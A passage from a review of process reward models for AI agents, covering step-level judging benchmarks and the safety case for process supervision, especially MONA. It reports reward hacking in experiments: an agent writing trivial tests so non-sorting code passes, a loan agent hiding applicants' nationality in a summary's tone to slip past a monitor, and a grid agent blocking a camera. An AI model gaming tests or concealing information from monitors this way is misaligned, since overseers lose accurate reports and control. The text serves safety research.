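Stopping at the first error would leave half of this run unlabeled, including the recovery. Labeling every step keeps that information, but the annotator must then decide which later steps depend on the mistake, which can be hard in a long conversation with several requests.

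The instructions for the judge models are also inconsistent about hindsight. The judge must assess each step only on what the agent could have known at the time, but it may count a false statement as neutral if nothing later relies on it, which it can learn only by reading the later steps.

A run's outcome often doesn't match the human labels of its steps. In failed runs, people judged 25.5% (HotpotQA) to 64.3% (BFCL) of the steps correct. In successful runs, they judged 3.8% (BFCL) to 14.0% (HotpotQA) wrong, the agent equivalent of trace errors. Copying step labels from outcomes would therefore train a PRM to treat nearly two thirds of the steps in failed BFCL runs as wrong, although people judged them correct.

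### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators had computer-science degrees and at least a year of experience with language models, and they had to pass a test. Two of them labeled each run independently, then resolved disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, well above the 0.34 that Uesato and colleagues got when their annotators looked for wrong steps in solutions that reached the correct answer.

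The error-propagation rule probably raises agreement between annotators. If two annotators agree on where a mistake began and where its effects ended, they will also agree on all the steps in between, so one long sequence of errors can add many matching labels that took only a single judgment.

The annotators all saw the same official solutions and labels from three language models, because the harder tasks had proved too ambiguous in pilot studies. Their final labels matched those of any one model only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so they didn't simply copy them. Fan and colleagues then had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' labels, and 84.06% of the new labels matched the original ones. They take this as a sign that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The five-point drop in agreement could equally mean that seeing the models' labels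 had raised agreement somewhat, but even 84% is good for a task this open-ended.

### Finding the first error, and judges that approve too much

Fan and colleagues score judge models in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human one. Long runs count for more, and a single mistake can affect many labels. First-Error Accuracy counts each run once, as correct if the judge gives its first −1 to the same step as the annotators did, or gives no −1 if they gave none.

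These are some of the results for 20 models:

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-Error Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Even the best judge chose the wrong step as the first error, missed an error, or reported one where there was none in about a third of the runs. Judging from the benchmark's statistics, about 63% of all steps are correct, so a judge that approved every step would get roughly that step accuracy. Most of the open-weight models scored no higher than this baseline.

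First-Error Accuracy has a similar weakness. Unlike under ProcessBench's F1, a judge that never reports an error gets credit for every run without a wrong step, and there are many such runs, since 472 of the 1,000 succeeded. Reporting accuracy separately for runs with and without a wrong step would be more informative.

This matters because the judges do give +1 too often. Fan and colleagues examined the strongest commercial and open-weight models in detail and found that both gave it to wrong steps as well as neutral ones, the open-weight model more often. Neutral steps were the hardest to recognize, because their value often depends on what the agent does with the result. If an agent reads a page and finds nothing, the visit could be sensible exploration, a waste of time or a necessary part of a thorough search.

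Judges of whole runs have the same bias. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people had judged each run. The models mistook failures for successes far more often than the reverse, typically when the agent said it had finished. On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average accuracy was 52%. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. Mistaking failure for success is the more dangerous error when an agent can spend money or delete files, because approving a bad action lets it happen.

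Even imperfect step labels helped to choose between finished runs. On GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode picked a successful run out of eight for 56.6% of the tasks using only its verdict on each whole run. It reached 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the runs it had labeled successful. Majority voting scored 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 77.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the step labels added about four successes.

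The error-propagation rule contributed to this result. When the same judge rated each step without carrying errors forward, its score fell from 64.2% to 50.9%. Without the rule, Gemini 3 Flash Preview also lost 5.7 points, but the non-thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 3.7. Carrying errors forward presumably helps only if the judge can tell where an error starts. A judge that wrongly marks a step as a mistake will also mark down the good steps after it.

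### Long runs

Judging gets harder as runs get longer. On the longest quarter of runs in each part of AgentProcessBench, the models' step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower and their First-Error Accuracy 11 to 22 points lower. In a long run, a judge has more text to read, and the evidence against a step may be many turns away. To address this, one study from April 2026 checks each step more thoroughly, while another from the same month scores the finished run instead.

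### Data analysis: harmless failures and silent errors

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyze data by writing and running code. In such analysis, an error message doesn't reliably show that a step was bad. An agent may guess that a table has a column called "dataset", get an error, look at the real column names and continue. The failed guess did little harm and led the agent to what it needed.

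A silent error is the reverse, in which the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. In one of their examples, an agent had to map the areas at risk of deforestation within 5.5 kilometers of planned roads. The agent reported that it had drawn the zone and saved the map, and the program confirmed that the file was saved, but the zone was missing from the map. A PRM that reads only the code and the success message cannot detect this error.

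Existing PRMs tended to penalize harmless failures and reward silent errors. This combination is damaging because it can favor a wrong run over a correct one. In an invented example, an agent in run A guesses a column name wrongly, recovers and gets the right answer. In run B, it treats missing values, recorded as −1, as real measurements and gets a wrong answer without any error message.

| | Run A (right answer) | Run B (wrong answer) |
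|---|---|---|
| PRM that trusts error messages | 0, 1, 1, 1 (average 0.75) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1.00) |
| PRM that recognizes both cases | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 (average 0.88) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (average 0.25) |

The PRM that relies on error messages picks the wrong run, and sampling more runs increases the chance that it picks one like B. Qwen's 7B mathematics PRM behaved this way on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions. Its accuracy fell from 29.56% when it chose among four runs to 24.00% when it chose among 16.

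Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM, to give 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake the agent can recover from and 0 to one it can't. DataPRM can also write and run code before scoring a step, so it can open the data file or query another model about the saved map. Most of its training labels came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which followed examples that human experts had checked. In a spot check of 100 labels, 86% were right.

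With 16 runs to choose from, these were the results:

| Selection method | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.00% | 23.08% |
| ThinkPRM (14B) | 34.00% | 17.95% |
| Qwen's mathematics PRM (72B) | 29.11% | 20.51% |
| The agent's own model as judge (235B) | 39.77% | 24.36% |
| DataPRM (4B) | 40.89% | 25.64% |

DataPRM did best on both, but its lead over majority voting is modest. On ScienceAgentBench, it scored 20 out of 78 tasks, compared with 18 for majority voting. Its lead over the much larger mathematics PRMs is more convincing, and suggests that judging data analysis is a different skill from judging mathematics.

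Running code and using the middle score each added only about one percentage point on DABStep. A version that reasoned in text, with neither, reached 38.89%. Letting the model run code over several turns raised this to 39.77%, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.89%. The text-only version was already well ahead of every general PRM, so much of the advantage probably comes from training on data-analysis steps.

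Checking by experiment also takes more computation. DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per check, three times as many as GenPRM, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons without access to the environment.

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM in reinforcement learning, basing half of the reward on the outcome and half on the average step score. Averaging the step scores removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps. The resulting agent scored 78.73% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.84% on another, more than an agent trained only on outcomes.

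### SWE-TRACE: scoring the finished run against a rubric

Coding agents can take even longer to finish. Fixing a bug in a large codebase may require tens to hundreds of actions, most of them reading files or running tests, and it is often unclear whether opening a particular file was a good move. In training, *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole run after it ends, using a rubric written for that bug, instead of rewarding each action separately.

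A language model writes the rubric. The rubric lists the files and functions the agent should probably change, the kind of edit to expect, a reasonable number of steps, and signs of an orderly approach, such as changing something before rerunning tests. Each criterion has a weight, and the score s is the weighted total, between 0 and 1.

Han and colleagues scored whole runs mainly because they had no human labels for single steps. They had pairs of runs in which one was better, either because it passed the tests and the other didn't, or because a language model preferred it under the rubric. Such pairs don't show which action made the difference. According to the abstract, the model gives feedback on intermediate steps, but the reward in training is one number for the whole run. When used this way, the model resembles an ORM, except that it assesses how the agent worked as well as what it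 achieved.

The training reward combines the rubric score with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass,} \end{cases}$$

with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, a failed run earns at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7. A tidy failure can therefore never beat a messy success. The rubric only ranks runs that had the same test result. Like VeriGate's step scores, it lets the agent learn when every run fails, and if every run passes, the agent can learn to prefer the more efficient ones.

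When all the runs in a group have the same result, the rubric decides the entire GRPO update, however small the differences between the scores. A rubric that names the wrong file would steer the agent away from a valid fix elsewhere in the code. Web-Shepherd's rejected actions have a similar problem, because one known solution is treated as the only good one.

Han and colleagues compared the combined reward with test results alone on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

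| Agent | Reward | Issues resolved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 |
| 4B | Tests and rubric | 38.9% | 26,800 |
| 30B | Tests only | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| 30B | Tests and rubric | 63.5% | 27,600 |

The rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points, or about a dozen issues in each case, and reduced token use by a tenth. With 500 issues, gains of this size could be partly luck, but a rubric that penalizes needless steps would be expected to reduce token use.

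After training, Han and colleagues used the same evaluator to score single actions. At each turn, the agent proposes several actions, the evaluator scores the run so far with each one added, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score. This raised the 30B agent's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Generating several complete runs and choosing among them gave 69.9%, and took 392 executions in the coding environment per issue instead of 128. Xi and colleagues found that an ORM trained on finished runs could mislead a search through unfinished ones. A rubric may work better because some of its criteria, such as whether the agent has found the right file, already apply halfway through a run.

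## The safety argument for step-level feedback, and an experiment that tests it

Most of the experiments so far used step scores to make models more accurate or agents more successful. The safety argument for process supervision rests on three claims: that people can follow reasoning they have approved step by step, that a system rewarded for the merits of each action gains nothing by later tampering with its feedback, and that this safety is possible without reducing performance.

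### Reasoning that people have approved

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case in *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organization that was working on AI for scientific literature reviews. In outcome-based systems, the developer adjusts every part to raise a final score, while in process-based systems, the developer divides the task into steps that people understand and supervises each one.

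Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they hadn't seen many similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, an AI system that advises on iron supplements could clarify the question, search for studies, drop the unreliable ones and summarize the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

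Ought gives two reasons to prefer this approach. It works for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results arrive too late to train on. It also leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that a very capable system may find it easier to raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task well.

They also expected strong pressure in the other direction, because developers can almost always improve a metric by training all the parts of a system together on it. The parts then no longer have separate meanings that a person could check. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose training did not reward the quality of its reasoning, fits that prediction.

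### Why tampering would bring no reward

Uesato and colleagues warned that an assistant trained on its users' satisfaction could manipulate them, for example by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence its users, but training would not favor actions because they do.

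The alternative is to penalize tampering whenever someone discovers it. That works only for tampering people can detect, and a gradual shift in users' preferences is hard to measure.

### The negative alignment tax, and what the early studies tested

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues said process supervision had a negative alignment tax because their PRM picked right answers more often than their ORM. They hoped this result from mathematics would encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

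They also called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they never used the PRM to train the generator, so no model in their experiments received that reward.

| Claim | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the reasoning | Partly tested, by counting wrong steps | Asserted |
| Tampering brings no reward | Argued but not tested | Asserted |
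| Performance doesn't suffer | Tested, with a near-tie | Tested, for choosing among solutions |

Counting wrong steps only partly tests the first claim, because a solution can be correct and still hard to follow. Uesato and colleagues used a training method suited to testing the claim about tampering. Their reinforcement learning against the PRM treated each step as a separate episode, so a step's reward did not depend on what came after it. But the experiment could not test that claim, because grade-school word problems give a model nothing to tamper with.

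### MONA's training rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the tampering argument in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps, such as blocking a camera and then exploiting the blind spot.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize

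$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The sum is the reward the agent expects to collect later, so an action that sets up a later hack gets credit for it. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

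Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule an agent can gain by influencing the current state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. The agent therefore still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is.

### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In all three test environments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions.

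**Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

Suppose easy and thorough tests both get the full 0.1 for correctness, and the code then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ignoring small adjustments for length and format, ordinary reinforcement learning gives easy tests a total reward of 1.1 and thorough tests 0.7, so it favors easy tests. MONA gives both a reward of 0.1, so it doesn't favor easy tests.

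After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that incorrect code could pass. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither had trained on.

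The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this instruction affected what the agents explored during training.

**Loan applications.** The agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

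$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agent exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Given the same finances, it described an English applicant, whom the data labeled for rejection, more negatively than a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 with or without the change.

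The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. The overseer's approval came from a policy that pushes in only one box, which gave the overseer perfect foresight unless the researchers added noise.

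*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates of reward hacking and intended behavior from DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent's rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behavior. This matters because a method could appear safe only because its agents never discovered the hack. When the researchers counted rewards further into the future during training, hacking became more common again.

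These experiments support the tampering argument, but only for some forms of step-level feedback. The ordinary agents also had step-level feedback, and they still learned multi-step hacks. Keeping later rewards from counting towards earlier steps prevented the hacks, and a method can be called "process supervision" without doing this.

### What MONA costs

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. How much it loses depends on the overseer. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would obtain after the action, MONA chooses the action that maximizes

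$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{expert}}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's expected reward from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it looks for the best action at every step instead of copying the expert's choice. If the approval reflects the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal one.

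But an overseer can't approve of a good move that it doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. In Go, missing such a move would only be a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling move is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

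The negative alignment tax therefore doesn't carry over to MONA. Lightman and colleagues did not restrict how a policy learns. MONA does, and this restriction provides its protection but can also lower the agent's reward. In the coding experiment, it lowered only the reward that the agent could manipulate, but a developer with a reliable reward would have given up some of that reward for no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring instead.

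### Heath's attempt to learn the approval

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with learned approval. One simple classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behavior, another predicted whether it belonged to hacking, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

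This is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The classifiers also had to be trained on examples of hacking, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the hack.

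### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns how much the overseer has to foresee. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects a very high alignment tax for advanced systems. He compares such a system to an employee who cares only about how the next email would look to the boss and believes the world will end when it is sent. This employee has no reason to take a step whose value depends on many details of the project unless the boss knows those details too. Auditing one step properly could then take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

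Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than making one. The agent can explain its action, and an overseer can spend far longer on a judgment during training than would be practical after deployment. Their overseers for the coding and loan tasks checked only a few narrow things, yet the agents did well. But those tasks had only two steps, so they hardly test Byrnes's concern about long projects.

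Using a better forecaster has its own risk. If the loan agent's overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, an agent could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Agents can still gain by persuading the overseer that a poor step is good. Byrnes accepts that this is much less dangerous than learning to seize power in the real world. As a remedy, Farquhar and colleagues propose keeping steps small enough to judge and combining MONA with other kinds of oversight.

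Another objection from Byrnes, which is harder to answer, is that a system may develop preferences about the distant future even if training never rewards them, because predicting the future helps it predict what an auditor will approve. Those preferences might cause no visible harm until acting on them no longer pleases the auditor, and by then a correction may come too late. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA only removes an incentive and can't guarantee how an agent will behave.

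The claim that people can follow approved reasoning has a separate weakness. Uesato and colleagues warn that written steps may not show how the model reached its answer, because most of the computation happens inside the network. The loan summaries, for example, listed income, debts and employment, but their tone carried the information that decided the case. Ought's answer is to limit how much hidden computation a system can do between visible steps. Byrnes doubts that such a system could do much useful work. Training a model to write reasoning that a judge approves of can also make the text less informative about what the model is doing.

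The tampering argument depends less on honest reasoning. It requires the overseer to judge the agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, before seeing their results.

### Whether PRMs for agents keep the protection

Farquhar and colleagues say that approval must not depend on the observed consequences of an action, and they name Math-Shepherd's method as one that this excludes. The requirement also rules out the kind of labels used in the two AgentPRM studies, though Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss those studies.

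Choudhury's training can look like MONA because it chooses each action to maximize that action's own score. But the score is an average of how earlier runs ended:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where V is the reward the previous agent went on to collect. The later rewards that MONA removes are back inside the score. Estimating these scores and improving the agent in repeated rounds is a standard form of ordinary reinforcement learning.

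Suppose an AgentPRM were trained on the test-writing task. If nine out of ten runs with easy tests succeeded, and six out of ten with thorough tests did, writing easy tests would be labeled 0.9 and writing thorough ones 0.6. Training with this PRM would teach the agent to write easy tests, the hack that MONA prevented, even though a human reader would prefer thorough ones.

An experiment with the loan task demonstrates this danger. Farquhar and colleagues kept MONA's training rule but replaced the language model's rating of each summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of a model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Scoring one step at a time didn't prevent this when the score depended on the loan decision that followed.

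Human labels alone don't solve the problem either. If training adds up the scores of all the steps, an early action still gets credit for making later steps look good. The same happens when an algorithm such as GRPO gives one reward to a whole run. The result can also influence a step's label if the annotator reads the rest of the run before labeling it.

| Method | Source of the step's score | Can later results raise the step's reward? |
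|---|---|---|
| Human-labeled PRM, scores added up | Judgment of the step | Yes |
| Math-Shepherd and both AgentPRMs | Results of runs or continuations | Yes |
| DM-PRM | A model that knows whether the run succeeded | Yes |
| MONA | Forecast made before the result | No |

This loss of protection hardly matters when a program checks success reliably and the agent can't interfere with the check, because rewarding whatever leads to success is then reasonable. ALFWorld is close to that case, and retraining the PRM on new runs helped there. Retraining would not help if the agent had learned to corrupt the success check, because the new labels would also record the corrupted runs as successes.

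Web-Shepherd comes closer to what the safety argument requires because it scores a proposed action against a checklist before the agent carries it out. Web-Shepherd used these scores only to choose among actions, not to train an agent. To keep MONA's protection in training, a developer would also have to reward each action only for its own score, and accept that the agent may learn to propose actions that only look like progress on the checklist.
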